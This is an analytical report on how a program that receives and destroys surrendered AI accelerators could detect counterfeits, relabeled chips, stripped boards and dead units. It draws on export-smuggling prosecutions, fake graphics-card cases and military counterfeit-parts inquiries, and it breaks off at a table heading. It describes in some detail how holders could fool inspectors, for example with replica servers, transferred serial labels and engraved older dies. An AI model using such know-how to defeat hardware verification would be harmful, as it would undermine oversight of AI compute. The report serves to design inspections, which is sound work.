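# Authenticating surrendered AI chips: counterfeits, relabeling and substitution

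## What a surrender program has to establish

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are the processors that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. Developers of the most capable models need thousands of these chips working together, and the chips are costly and hard to make, so several proposals for slowing or controlling AI development focus on them. Some of these proposals would have owners surrender some of their chips.

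Under a surrender program, a holder of AI accelerators, which may be a person, company or state, would owe a number of them to a receiving authority. The authority would examine the hardware it receives, destroy it and credit the holder. A holder could get the credit and keep a real accelerator by delivering an imitation, a cheaper chip under a false label, or a genuine board with its processor missing. This is substitution, and authentication is the work of detecting it.

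No surrender program for AI chips appears to exist, so evidence on how well one would work has to come from related areas, such as the trade in counterfeit parts and the inspection of exported chips. Any conclusions drawn from it about surrendered accelerators are inferences.

### Proposals that would need one

Verification research has concentrated on where chips are and what they compute. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe inspectors who visit data centers, count the chips and set up cameras to ensure that declared chips are not moved. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes a further step, in which inspectors catalog each chip's unique identifier and compare it with a declared inventory. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and location of computing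 resources among the things that states can verify now or soon. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that rules about the computations themselves cannot be verified for data centers today, but could be after about five years of serious effort. Destroying chips removes the need to verify what they compute, but the authority still has to be sure what hardware it has destroyed.

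A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, comes closer to surrender (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). States led by the US and China would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into monitored facilities within 120 days. They would file a register of the chips' type, quantity and location, with serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available. Broken and surplus chips would count as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. No state could destroy chips unsupervised or salvage parts without permission. An appendix suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, to certify their destruction and keep anyone from repairing them. This buyback would be a small surrender program, but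 the draft leaves the details of destruction to an unwritten annex.

The draft's first choice for working chips is monitoring, with destruction as a fallback. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, If Anyone Builds It's web version of the text, says centralized chips would be easier to destroy if a state kept breaking the treaty. Plan A, a 2026 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is similar. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says existing chips would go to audited sites. If the deal collapsed, computing power added since its start would be destroyed in place, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Kill switches under the rival's control, or placing data centers in third countries, would make this possible.

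The closest thing to a delivery procedure is a proposal from export control. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that the US Bureau of Industry and Security pick serial numbers at random and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check each chip and return it. They warn that owners might move a serial number from one chip to another, or send a replica with the correct identifiers. A surrender program would face both tricks, and because it would shred the chips, little would be left to examine later if it had made a mistake.

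### The layers of an accelerator

An accelerator has several physical layers, and different factories make them. Scher and colleagues name memory fabrication, logic chip fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly as the production steps their treaty would monitor.

The die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and a package carries it. In the H100 and similar accelerators, the package also holds stacks of high-bandwidth memory (80 gigabytes in an H100), millimeters from the die so that data can move quickly. The package sits on a board or module with power components, connectors and a small memory chip for firmware, the low-level software that starts the device. A typical server holds eight of these modules, along with ordinary processors, network cards, fans and power supplies.

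A consumer graphics card also has a die, a package and a board, but its memory chips usually sit on the board around the package. It has monitor ports and commonly its own fans. Some cheaper data center cards are built partly the same way, so memory on the board does not by itself prove fraud.

One layer of the hardware can be genuine while another is fake. A genuine server can hold modules with dead dies, a genuine module can carry a package from a cheaper product, and a genuine package can contain a die that never worked. Identity marks are also on different layers, typically a label on the board, an engraving on the package and a number inside the silicon. Someone with the right soldering equipment can therefore move a working package to another board, hand in the original board with its label, and keep the computing power. Scher and colleagues concede that a chip's function and capabilities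 are hard to determine from the outside.

### Four questions about each object

An authority has to establish whether a surrendered object is the model the holder claims, whether it is the particular unit on the list, whether it is complete and working, and whether it is the same object that later reaches the shredder.

These questions can have different answers for the same chip. An H100 that the holder bought last week from a reseller is the right model but not the listed unit. A listed H100 with a burnt-out die is the right unit but does not work. A working accelerator can pass every test and then be smuggled out, while a scrap board is shredded under its serial number.

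How much each answer matters depends on whether the rule names specific units or sets a quota. Scher and colleagues cite arms control precedents for both. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the ships that each navy had to scrap, while the START treaty of 1991 set ceilings that required the US and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. If the rule names specific accelerators, the authority has to establish which one it has received. Any unit of the right model will satisfy a quota, but if the quota is measured in computing capacity, the authority has to watch for holders who pass off a weaker model as a stronger one.

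Broken chips complicate the count. Counting them as working makes sense when a register lists the specific chips to be surrendered, because the authority wants the broken ones too. Under a quota that specifies only a number of chips, the same rule would give holders a reason to buy broken H100s cheaply and surrender them in place of working ones. A program that paid less for broken chips would have to test whether each chip worked before paying for it.

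### When substitution pays

Making a fake costs money and carries risk, so a holder needs a reason to do it. If no list or quota covers a chip and nobody pays the holder to surrender it, the holder can keep it, and delivering a fake would only attract attention.

A list or quota changes the calculation because a missing unit has consequences. Suppose a holder values an accelerator at V and a passable fake costs c. The authority catches the fake with probability p, and the holder then loses the real accelerator and pays a fine F. If there is no payment for surrender, an honest holder ends up with nothing and a cheat can expect (1 − p)V − c − pF. A holder who cares only about expected money will therefore substitute a fake when p is below (V − c)/(V + F). Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each. Taking that price as V, with a $2,000 fake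 and a $100,000 fine, both invented for illustration, the threshold is about 22 percent. A state that wants a secret AI project may value the chip far above its price and be undeterred by any fine, in which case the threshold approaches 100 percent.

Paying per unit creates a separate motive to submit fakes, because anyone who can make a passable one for less than the payment can profit, even if they never owned an accelerator. A compulsory US program would probably create both motives, since the government must compensate owners when it takes private property for public use.

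Authentication does not address accelerators that the holder never declared. Suppose a state owns 10,000 accelerators, registers 9,500, and agrees to destroy 90 percent of the registered units. The authority expects to receive 8,550. If all of them are real, the state keeps 1,450 accelerators, compared with 1,000 if it had registered everything. If one in ten of the surrendered objects is a fake that passes inspection, the state keeps another 855, for a total of 2,305. Better authentication can recover those 855, but not the 500 that were never registered.

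Finding unregistered chips is a separate task that relies on sales records, intelligence services, inspections and whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also separates checks on declared computing from the search for hidden data centers and scattered collections of chips. Estimates of what a search would miss vary. The Plan A forecasters think the US and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Scher and colleagues think it likely that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. With a range that wide, any precise figure seems optimistic.

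### How this differs from ordinary counterfeiting

Most knowledge about fake chips comes from commercial counterfeiting, where the motives differ from those in a surrender program. The *Anti Counterfeiting Task Force Whitepaper* from the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), a US trade body, explains that counterfeiters try to make purchasers believe they are buying legitimate products. Counterfeiters do this for money. Buyers want a part that works, so they install it and run it, and they may discover a bad one when it fails early.

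A receiving authority never uses the surrendered object, so a fake has to pass only one inspection before the authority itself destroys the evidence. The forger can spend up to what the retained accelerator is worth to its holder, whereas a market counterfeiter must spend less than the fake's selling price. The authority's advantage over a buyer is that it can cut open any object it likes, because it was going to destroy the object anyway.

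*Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014) sorts counterfeits into seven classes. The definitions come from the electronic parts trade, and the last column of the table applies them to surrendered chips.

| Class | Meaning in the parts trade | Use to a holder who wants to keep real accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Recycled | A used part sold as new | High: dead or worn-out genuine accelerators |
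| Remarked | A part with false markings in place of its own | High: a cheaper model under a better name, or a false serial number |
| Overproduced | A part that a factory makes beyond its contract | Low, unless the part is faulty |
| Cloned | An unauthorized copy of a design | Low for a working copy; a lookalike that does not work may serve |
| Defective or out of specification | A part that failed the maker's standards | High for a holder who can obtain rejects |
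| Tampered | A part with an altered die, package or firmware | Moderate: firmware that reports a false model or number |
| Falsely documented | A part with forged certificates or history | High: false purchase, repair or destruction records |

Substitution benefits a holder only if the substitute looks authentic but is worth much less than the original. Working clones and overproduced chips therefore rank low, because they compute as well as the original, and a holder who surrenders one in its place gives up as much computing power as it keeps. A holder with a secret supply of such chips would just keep them, which is the problem of undeclared stock again.

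Recycled and remarked parts together account for more than 80 percent of counterfeit incidents, according to Guin and colleagues, so existing detection methods have been used most on two classes that matter here. Scratches or the mark of a heat sink suggest that a supposedly new chip in the parts trade has been used, but these signs are less useful in a surrender program, because nearly every honestly surrendered accelerator will have been used too.

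### Three kinds of holder

Individuals have the fewest means of cheating. Few people own more than 16 H100s, according to Scher and colleagues, so most would fall below the threshold of their treaty, though a program that pays for chips might reach them. An individual can swap labels, modify firmware with other people's tools, or buy broken cards online. Individuals may also hand in fakes unknowingly. Guin and colleagues report that even authorized distributors encounter counterfeit parts. Someone who bought an accelerator second-hand may not know what is under the heat sink, so a failed test does not prove fraud.

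A company with data centers has technicians, repair benches, spare boards and a regular supply of dead accelerators. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 processors at a US supercomputing center, where staff physically replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would replace about 450 a year. Any that did not go back to the supplier would make good substitutes, because they are genuine parts, some have listed serial numbers, and they are no longer much use to the operator. A company also has purchase records that an auditor can read and employees who may report a substitution.

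A state can also draw on laboratories and official secrecy, and it may control a chip maker. A cooperative factory could put rejected dies into genuine packages with authentic markings, and it might also falsify production records or secret keys. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) explains that an untrusted foundry or test site can ship defective parts as genuine without the chip designer's knowledge. China has little control over the production of Nvidia's chips, most of which depend on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. But it has a growing domestic chip industry, and American inspectors would have reason to doubt what Chinese companies said about their own accelerators. Chinese inspectors would have the same reason to doubt Nvidia, an American company whose records would be the natural reference for most of the accelerators the US surrendered.

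## How fakes and stripped units have been passed off

The best records of fake AI hardware come from export control, where smugglers had to convince inspectors that servers were still in a warehouse, and from the market for Nvidia's RTX 4090, an expensive gaming card that also runs AI models. These cases cover most of what a dishonest holder could hand in: a replica, a real board with a false die, an older chip marked as a newer one, a board stripped of its die and memory, or a genuine unit that no longer works.

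### Replica servers in the Super Micro case

The largest known attempt to deceive inspectors with fake AI hardware involves Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's accelerators. In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with conspiring to send its servers to China without a license. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive says the company was deceived.

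Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Sun's plea does not prove every detail of the March indictment, and everything below about Liaw and Chang is allegation.

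The scheme described in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* depended on a buyer in Southeast Asia that prosecutors call Company-1. Bloomberg identified the buyer as OBON Corp of Bangkok, but Reuters could not immediately verify this (*US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. At least $510 million worth went there between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

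On paper, Company-1 still had all these servers, and Super Micro's compliance team wanted to see them. As the orders grew, the team held shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the defendants responded by filling the storage sites with thousands of dummy servers, non-working physical copies of Super Micro's products.

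Super Micro audited one of Company-1's rented warehouses in August 2025. Its compliance team counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), but prosecutors say the real equipment had already gone to China. If each server was supposed to hold eight accelerators, the count covered almost 17,000 of them, which would be worth about $520 million at the H100 price used earlier.

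The quality of the replicas is hard to judge from this case, because the audit was compromised in other ways that could have let even poor replicas pass. One auditor was away, staying with a buyer in Southeast Asia, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors also allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and worked with Company-1's executives to control access. False leases made Company-1 appear to have enough data center space for everything it was buying.

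The Commerce Department arranged its own inspection for December 2025. Before it took place, Sun and another broker unpacked some of the replicas from the August audit, used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial numbers, and put the replicas back in Super Micro's boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them. EconoTimes dates the recording to December 18, the day before the inspection, and adds that Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Department of Justice calls this an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say that it worked, so the case is weak evidence that replicas can fool federal inspectors.

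Accounts differ on where the stickers came from. The Department of Justice describes the two men removing labels from the boxes and replicas and attaching labels to them. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that the labels and serial numbers came off the real machines and went onto the dummies. The difference matters to a receiving authority because a sticker from a real server carries a valid number in the manufacturer's own print, so it would pass both a check against the production record and a close look at the label. A newly printed sticker could carry the right number but have the wrong paper, ink or typeface.

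Stickers let the same replicas be used more than once. Perhaps the Commerce Department had asked about different servers from the ones Super Micro audited. If so, new stickers would have let the August replicas be used again in December. A surrender program would prevent this reuse by destroying each replica after accepting it, so the holder would have to pay for a new fake for every accelerator kept.

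The cost of replicas may not be much of a deterrent. Prosecutors have not published it, but eight H100s are worth about $250,000, so even a $5,000 replica would cost only 2 percent as much as the chips it stood in for. A replica server can fool an inspector who only counts closed boxes and reads stickers. The better defense is to open the case to check that the accelerator modules are there, then switch the server on to check that they respond. The authority would need a response from every accelerator, because a server with ordinary processors and no accelerators can still start up.

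### Real accelerators under false labels

Labels also played a part in Operation Gatekeeper, a US smuggling investigation that became public in December 2025. The goods were real, but the smugglers wanted them to look like something cheaper. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company pleaded guilty to smuggling and unlawful export. They and others exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Prosecutors also charged two businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, but the claims about them are allegations.

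Much of the detail comes from Commerce Department agent Tyler Fox's sworn statement in *Criminal Complaint* (2025). On May 12, 2025, an undercover agent visited a New Jersey warehouse and watched two men replace or cover the Nvidia labels on accelerator baseboards, the large boards that each hold several accelerators. The new labels carried barcodes and the name "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. One of the men said the change was for "export purposes".

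By the next day, the boxes had new labels on the outside that described the contents as an "Adapter Group" made in Taiwan and carried new serial numbers and QR codes. Someone had also taped over the anti-tampering tape. Since March, a New York shipping company had been filing export records for "adapter" goods that it marked as needing no license.

A holder could use the same trick to keep accelerators off a register, since an inspector looking for H200s might walk past a pallet labeled as adapters. Relabeling can also help with substitution, because labels removed from real accelerators can be put on fakes. In a separate shipment, a smuggler told an employee at Yuan's company to cut the Nvidia labels off 85 packaged A100s, the generation before the H100. The employee was cooperating with investigators and gave them the labels, but a dishonest holder could have reused the labels on other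 hardware.

The relabeling also made the hardware harder for the government to identify. Agents detained about $30.3 million worth of equipment from the New Jersey warehouse, including 91 H200 baseboards and 31 servers. Fox lists another 23 Nvidia baseboards in the agents' possession as "unknown part and model due to label modifications". The agents may not have tried very hard to identify them, since a criminal complaint does not need every part number. But a baseboard cannot run until it is installed in a compatible server with power and cooling, so a receiving authority that relied on labels could easily have the same trouble identifying hardware.

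The inspections described in the complaint were real, though some accounts of the case give the impression that the smugglers faked them. After agents removed the equipment, its owners believed that the undercover agent had stolen it. They offered $1 million to get it back but insisted on checking it before they paid. Yuan allegedly helped organize six inspectors, at least four of them from his own company, and agreed to keep them from mentioning China. On May 27 the inspectors opened each box and compared its contents with an inventory and photographs of the altered labels, and payment followed.

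The smugglers had every box opened before they paid $1 million. That check was apparently stricter than the count of 2,107 servers at Company-1's warehouse. The smugglers were checking on their own behalf and had no reason to want a wrong result. A receiving authority would need inspectors with the same incentive to be accurate.

Even this inventory does not match the government's. Both lists have 91 H200 baseboards, but the inspectors' list has 14 "cards" where the government's has 14 boxes of ten H200s each, and 2 whole servers where the government's has 31. Some of the differences probably come from what each side counted as one item. A surrender program would have to define the unit in advance, because an H200 baseboard carries eight accelerators, and a holder who surrendered one accelerator but was credited with a whole baseboard could keep the other seven without forging anything.

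### False dies and older chips

A forger who expects the authority to open the case has to imitate the accelerator itself. The closest public evidence comes from fake RTX 4090s, which repair technicians have been finding since 2024. The card launched in 2022 at $1,599, and US export rules have restricted its sale to China since late 2023, which helped keep prices high. It is a useful stand-in for a data center accelerator because it is valuable and widely owned. But most buyers are individuals who never look under the heat sink, so a fake that fools them might not get past a trained inspector.

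Some of the fakes contained a real die from the wrong product. The RTX 4090 uses a die called AD102. Forgers took GA102 dies, which Nvidia used in its previous generation of cards, and engraved them with AD102 markings. The two are nearly the same size, with a GA102 measuring 628 square millimeters and an AD102 about 609. If both were perfect squares, their sides would differ by less than 0.4 millimeters, which is too little to notice by eye but enough to measure with a cheap digital caliper. The circuits differ much more, since an AD102 has about 76 billion transistors and a GA102 about 28 billion.

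Other fakes had no working silicon. Technicians found pieces of plastic shaped to look like dies, and replica parts also turned up in October 2026. In one group of four RTX 4090s sent for repair, three were fake. That is weak evidence of how common fakes are, because owners send in cards that do not work, and fakes are much less likely to work than real cards.

The same bias makes it hard to say how well the fakes performed. A plastic die can't run, but a GA102 could in principle, since it is a real graphics processor. Cards that surface on a repair bench are poor evidence that anyone has made one pass as a working RTX 4090. Older fakes did run. For years, sellers have reprogrammed the firmware of cheap Nvidia cards so that a computer displays the name of a better model, and in 2018 the free diagnostic program GPU-Z began to warn users about them. A model name on a screen is therefore little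 better than a sticker as evidence of what a receiving authority has been given.

The data center equivalent would be an A100 passed off as an H100. Their dies are even closer in size, at 826 and 814 square millimeters, but their prices are much further apart. The 85 A100s in the Gatekeeper case were worth about $663,000, or $7,800 each, compared with roughly $31,000 for an H100. A holder who surrendered a working A100 as an H100 would come out about $23,000 ahead.

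The holder would also give up about a third of the computing power saved by the swap, because a working A100 is rated at about a third of an H100's speed on the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. A dead A100 avoids this loss and looks the same from the outside, but it would fail as soon as the authority tried to run it. A working A100 would start normally, and the swap would show only when someone timed the chip.

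A plastic die costs next to nothing, but the rest of the unit won't look right without a real board. These boards are easy to find because a whole trade produces them as waste.

### Boards left over from repair and conversion

A standard RTX 4090 is a poor fit for a server because it is three or more slots thick and its fans blow hot air around the inside of the case. To convert the cards for servers, workshops in China heat the board until the solder melts, lift off the package containing the AD102 die, along with the memory chips, and solder them to a new, slimmer board with a cooler that pushes air out of the back. Some workshops also double the memory from 24 to 48 gigabytes, which makes the card more useful for large AI models.

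After the conversion, the workshop has a modified card to sell and the original board without its GPU chip. It also has the original cooler, back plate and box, often with the serial number still attached. With the cooler screwed back on, the stripped board looks like an ordinary RTX 4090. Buyers have paid for such cards and later learned from a repair technician that there were only bare solder pads under the heat sink.

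Repairs can also leave incomplete units behind. Restricted accelerators such as the A100 and H100 have no official service in China, so independent shops fix them. A shop that cannot get new parts will take them from other broken units.

An empty board is attractive to a holder in a surrender program because nearly everything about it is genuine. The label, connectors and firmware chip are the manufacturer's, and the serial number may match one on the authority's list. Removal is simpler with a data center accelerator because the die and memory come off together as one package. But the holder then needs another board to use the package, and H100 boards are not sold in shops. A large operator might have spares, and a state could have them made.

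An empty board is also the easiest of these substitutes to catch. It cannot run, and anyone who removes the heat sink will see that the chip is missing. A careful forger would fill the gap with a plastic die or a dead package from the same model. With the dead package, every visible part is authentic, and a visual check might find only signs of soldering, which legitimate repairs also leave.

### Dead and worn-out units

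A holder can make the simplest substitution without forgery, by handing in a broken H100 and keeping a working one. If the rule names specific units, the holder also has to move the working unit's label to the broken one.

A large operator already has dead accelerators, which an individual would have to buy. At the failure rate quoted earlier, an operator with 100,000 accelerators could accumulate more than a thousand dead ones in three years, enough to hide a working cluster of the same size.

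There appears to be no public case of someone passing off a dead data center accelerator as a working one to an inspector, but a milder deception has occurred in the second-hand graphics card market. When the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped using graphics cards for mining in September 2022, miners sold huge numbers of cards that had run day and night, and some sellers presented them as new or lightly used. Many still worked, so buyers could not tell from a quick test how much life the cards had left.

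Partial failures would cause a receiving authority similar trouble. An accelerator can start up, report the right model and finish a short calculation, then produce errors once it gets hot or fills its memory. A holder could sort the units in a data center and surrender the worst of those that still turn on. The authority would lose less than it would with a replica, since an unreliable H100 still has some value. But detecting the fault would require a longer run under full load, and the holder could claim that the unit worked when it was shipped.

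Anyone who surrenders a unit that fails to run can say it broke in transit, and accelerators do break that way. This is the main weakness of using a power test as proof of fraud. A plastic die or an engraved GA102 shows that somebody forged something, though not necessarily the person who handed it in, whereas an H100 that doesn't run may just be broken. One broken unit in a delivery of 500 is very weak evidence of fraud, but 50 would be hard to explain.

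The table compares the methods. The figures for cost are rough estimates because forgers do not publish their costs. Each check listed is the simplest one that would expose a basic version of the fake.

| What the holder hands in | Documented case | What the holder keeps | Cost to the holder | Simplest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A non-working replica | Dummy servers in the Super Micro case, 2025 (alleged) | The complete server with all its accelerators | Materials and labels; probably a few percent of the server's value at most | Open the case, or switch it on and get a response from every accelerator |
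| A genuine board with a false die | RTX 4090s with plastic dies | The real die and memory | Very little, if an empty board is at hand | Switch it on, or remove the heat sink and examine the die |
| An older chip marked as a newer one | GA102 dies engraved as AD102 | The newer chip | The older chip: about $7,800 for a working A100, less for a dead one | Measure the die, or time a calculation |
| A genuine board without its die and memory | RTX 4090 boards left over from conversions | The die and memory, ready for another board | Soldering work and a replacement board | Remove the heat sink |
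| A dead or worn-out genuine unit | Worn mining cards sold as new; no known case with data center accelerators | A working accelerator of the same model | Almost nothing for a large operator; the price of a broken unit for anyone else | Run it under full load |

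## What counterfeit parts in defense supply chains showed

Public evidence of fake AI hardware comes from a few criminal cases and some repair shops. The US military has a much longer record of dealing with counterfeit electronics, including counts, laboratory results and more than a decade of rules against them. Most of the parts were small, cheap chips, but their buyers, like an authority receiving surrendered AI chips, had to decide whether a chip matched its label.

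### The Senate inquiry

In March 2011 the Senate Armed Services Committee announced an investigation of counterfeit parts in the military's supply chain. Most of the public detail is in the transcript of its November hearing, *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2012). The final report, *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain*, followed in May 2012. It faulted both contractors and the Defense Department for failing to detect, test or report fakes, according to AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012).

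Committee staff asked several large defense contractors, and some of the laboratories that test parts for them, to list the suspected counterfeits they had found in 2009 and 2010. They reported about 1,800 cases involving a million parts. Staff then traced the parts in about 100 of these cases back from one seller to the next. More than 70 percent of the trails led to China, and most of the others led to known resale points in Canada and Britain for Chinese parts. China refused to let the investigators in, so they could not trace the parts to the workshops.

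These figures don't measure how many fakes the military had. The 1,800 cases include only parts that somebody caught, and Carl Levin, the committee's chairman, said they came from "just a slice of the defense contracting universe". The 70 percent figure applies to the cases that staff chose to trace, and there is no sign that they chose at random.

The committee's definition of counterfeits included used parts sold as new, and much of the raw material for counterfeits was electronic waste. Thomas Sharpe, an executive at the parts distributor SMT Corporation, told the hearing that on a 2008 visit to the Chinese city of Shantou he saw heaps of scrap circuit boards, and workers washing used chips in a river and drying them on the bank. Workshops then sand off the original markings, recoat the top to hide the scratches, and print a new part number, date or quality grade. Sharpe's interpreter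 said that local buyers accepted these chips at a 70 percent discount, knowing that up to 15 percent would not work. If that is right, at least 85 percent of the chips did work, and switching those on would not have shown that they were counterfeit.

### How one chip reached a Navy aircraft

The P-8A Poseidon is a Boeing 737 modified to hunt submarines. BAE Systems made its ice detection module, which used a chip made by Xilinx. Between the fall of 2008 and the spring of 2009, BAE bought about 300 of these chips from Tandex Test Labs in California. Tandex had bought them from Abacus Technologies in Florida, which had bought them from an affiliate of A Access Electronics in Shenzhen. The chips were used, but somebody had made them look new. Xilinx thought they might have come off old circuit boards, and that the heat needed to remove them could have damaged them.

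BAE had hired Tandex to find the chips and screen them for signs of counterfeiting. Tandex screened the first 50 and shipped the remaining 250 or so without inspecting them. The Senate Armed Services Committee describes no check by Abacus. BAE apparently relied on Tandex's screening when it built the modules. If the finished modules were tested, the tests did not stop them from reaching Boeing.

The fraud came to light by accident in December 2009, when a module failed on Boeing's flight line and the chip inside was found to have fallen out of its socket. BAE then examined dozens of others from the same lot and found bent leads (the metal legs that connect a chip to its board), inconsistent markings and signs of sanding. Chips that should have been identical were different sizes. These defects were visible without advanced equipment, so a careful look at all 300 chips would probably have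 stopped the counterfeits.

BAE told Boeing in January 2010 that the chips were unacceptable for use. Boeing did not tell the Navy until August 2011, after the committee had asked about them. The Boeing engineer in charge of the matter told the committee that many used parts tend to be as reliable as new ones. This may be true of some used parts, but Xilinx said it would be next to impossible to predict how much life these chips had left.

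A second case shows how a seller can defeat sampling. A supplier in China picked 18 memory chips and sent them for testing, which found them authentic. It then sold another 10,000, which the contractor L-3 Communications accepted without more tests, as its rules then allowed. L-3 put chips from the suspect lot into more than 500 cockpit display units for the C-27J and other aircraft. It became suspicious in November 2010, when the chip's failure rate rose from 8.5 to 27 percent.

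Some sellers splice genuine chips into the beginning, middle and end of a reel of fakes, because they know buyers test those places. Holders in a surrender program could use the same trick if they could choose or predict which accelerators went to the laboratory.

In a third case, the counterfeits came from scrap. A Massachusetts company sent 72 pounds of surplus parts as scrap to Technology Conservation Group, which recycled and resold electronics. Because the packaging looked original, Technology Conservation Group sold some of the transistors as new, and they ended up in night vision equipment for Navy helicopters. Two later customers rejected parts from the same lot, and a laboratory warned that the parts looked counterfeit, but Technology Conservation Group did not tell its earlier buyer about the warning. A receiving authority that hired a recycler to destroy accelerators would face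 a similar risk if the recycler also resold electronics.

### Sixteen undercover purchases

The committee also asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, to find out how easy it was to buy fakes. GAO's *DOD Supply Chain* (2012) describes how investigators invented a company with staff, a website and an entry in the federal contractor register. They applied to join three online platforms for buying military-grade parts. Two let them in, one after receiving made-up business references, and none of the three contacted the references.

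The investigators made 16 purchases, each usually a small batch of chips under one part number. Seven were for rare or obsolete parts. Five were for real part numbers with a manufacturing date after production of the part had ended. The other four were for part numbers that did not exist.

All 16 orders arrived, from 13 vendors in China. SMT, Sharpe's company, tested the 12 batches that had real part numbers and found every one to be suspect counterfeit. GAO did not test the other four because no genuine version could exist. Forty vendors had offered to supply the nonexistent parts. A vendor also offered to supply a part whose number the investigators had invented without basing it on a real one.

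GAO warns that its sample cannot be used to estimate how common counterfeits are on these platforms. It received offers from 396 vendors, 25 of them in the US, but bought from the first one among the lowest bidders that gave enough information to complete a purchase. It also sought parts that were hard or impossible to get legitimately.

The laboratory results are more useful to a receiving authority than the purchase totals. SMT ran seven to nine kinds of test on each batch, from visual inspection and X-rays to opening chips and examining the die. No batch failed every test. Failures ranged from three of nine tests to seven of nine, so an inspector who relied on one or two methods could have accepted some of the batches.

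Opening the chips caught some fakes but would have missed others. One batch contained dies from a competing manufacturer, with copyright dates six years apart. Another contained dies that matched the authentic part, but solvent removed the printing on the outside, and the chips carried a 2007 date even though the manufacturer confirmed that it had last shipped the part in 2003.

SMT could not call any of these parts counterfeit outright, because under industry standards only the product's manufacturer can do that. A surrender program would need to settle in advance who makes the final decision about whether a chip is counterfeit, especially if the holder and manufacturer are from rival countries.

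### The rules that followed

Congress acted before the committee had finished its report. Section 818 of the defense authorization act for 2012, which President Obama signed on December 31, 2011, required contractors to buy electronic parts from trusted suppliers whenever possible. It also created criminal penalties for knowingly trafficking in counterfeit military goods, according to ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts.

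Contractors also had to report suspect parts within 60 days to the Government-Industry Data Exchange Program (GIDEP), a database agencies and companies use to warn each other about bad parts. They could no longer bill the government for replacing counterfeits. The Missile Defense Agency had recently paid about $2.7 million to deal with suspect memory chips in the computers of its missile interceptors.

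GAO's *Counterfeit Parts* (2016) explains that the Defense Department put these duties into a contract clause in May 2014. The clause applies to contractors under the federal cost accounting standards, generally those with at least $50 million in government contracts. They must have a system for detecting and avoiding counterfeits and pass the requirement on to their subcontractors. The clause's definition of a counterfeit, quoted by the electronics trade publication I-Connect007, includes unauthorized substitution as well as copying and alteration, so it would probably cover a dead accelerator labeled with a working one's serial number.

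The department prefers parts from the original manufacturer or its authorized dealers. It ranks independent distributors lower and requires extra testing of their parts. This order of preference remains, but Congress has loosened the related law. Amendments for 2013 created exceptions to the rule on replacement costs, and amendments for 2016 widened them. The act for 2017 replaced the term "trusted suppliers" with "suppliers that meet anticounterfeiting requirements". A rule that took effect in December 2019 extended GIDEP reporting to contractors outside defense.

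Enforcement was slow. By early 2016, the agency that oversees defense contractors had not reviewed any individual contract for compliance with the new clause. Four of the seven contractors that GAO interviewed said some subcontractors had resisted the requirements because they believed the clause did not apply to them. In May 2026, more than 14 years after section 818 became law, Senate Judiciary Committee Chairman Charles Grassley (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense to ask how many contractors had broken the 60-day rule and how the department audited them.

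Prosecutors have continued to find fakes in military supplies. Grassley cites a 2019 fraud case in which the military and other buyers paid more than $20 million for Chinese-made counterfeits of American gear. The goods included 200 parkas meant to hide troops in Afghanistan from night vision equipment. The wearers did not know that the parkas lacked this protection. The goods were clothes rather than chips, but the sales ran from January 2013 to October 2018, after the new counterfeit rules became law.

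### What the counts measure

Several organizations have counted counterfeit parts, and their totals differ widely. The table includes a Commerce Department survey that Levin cited at the hearing. The GIDEP figure for 2009 and 2010 comes from Reuters' *Flood of fake Chinese parts in US military gear* (2012), and the recent ERAI figures come from Akhoundov's *2024 Annual Report* and *2025 Annual Report*.

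| Source | Period | Unit | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
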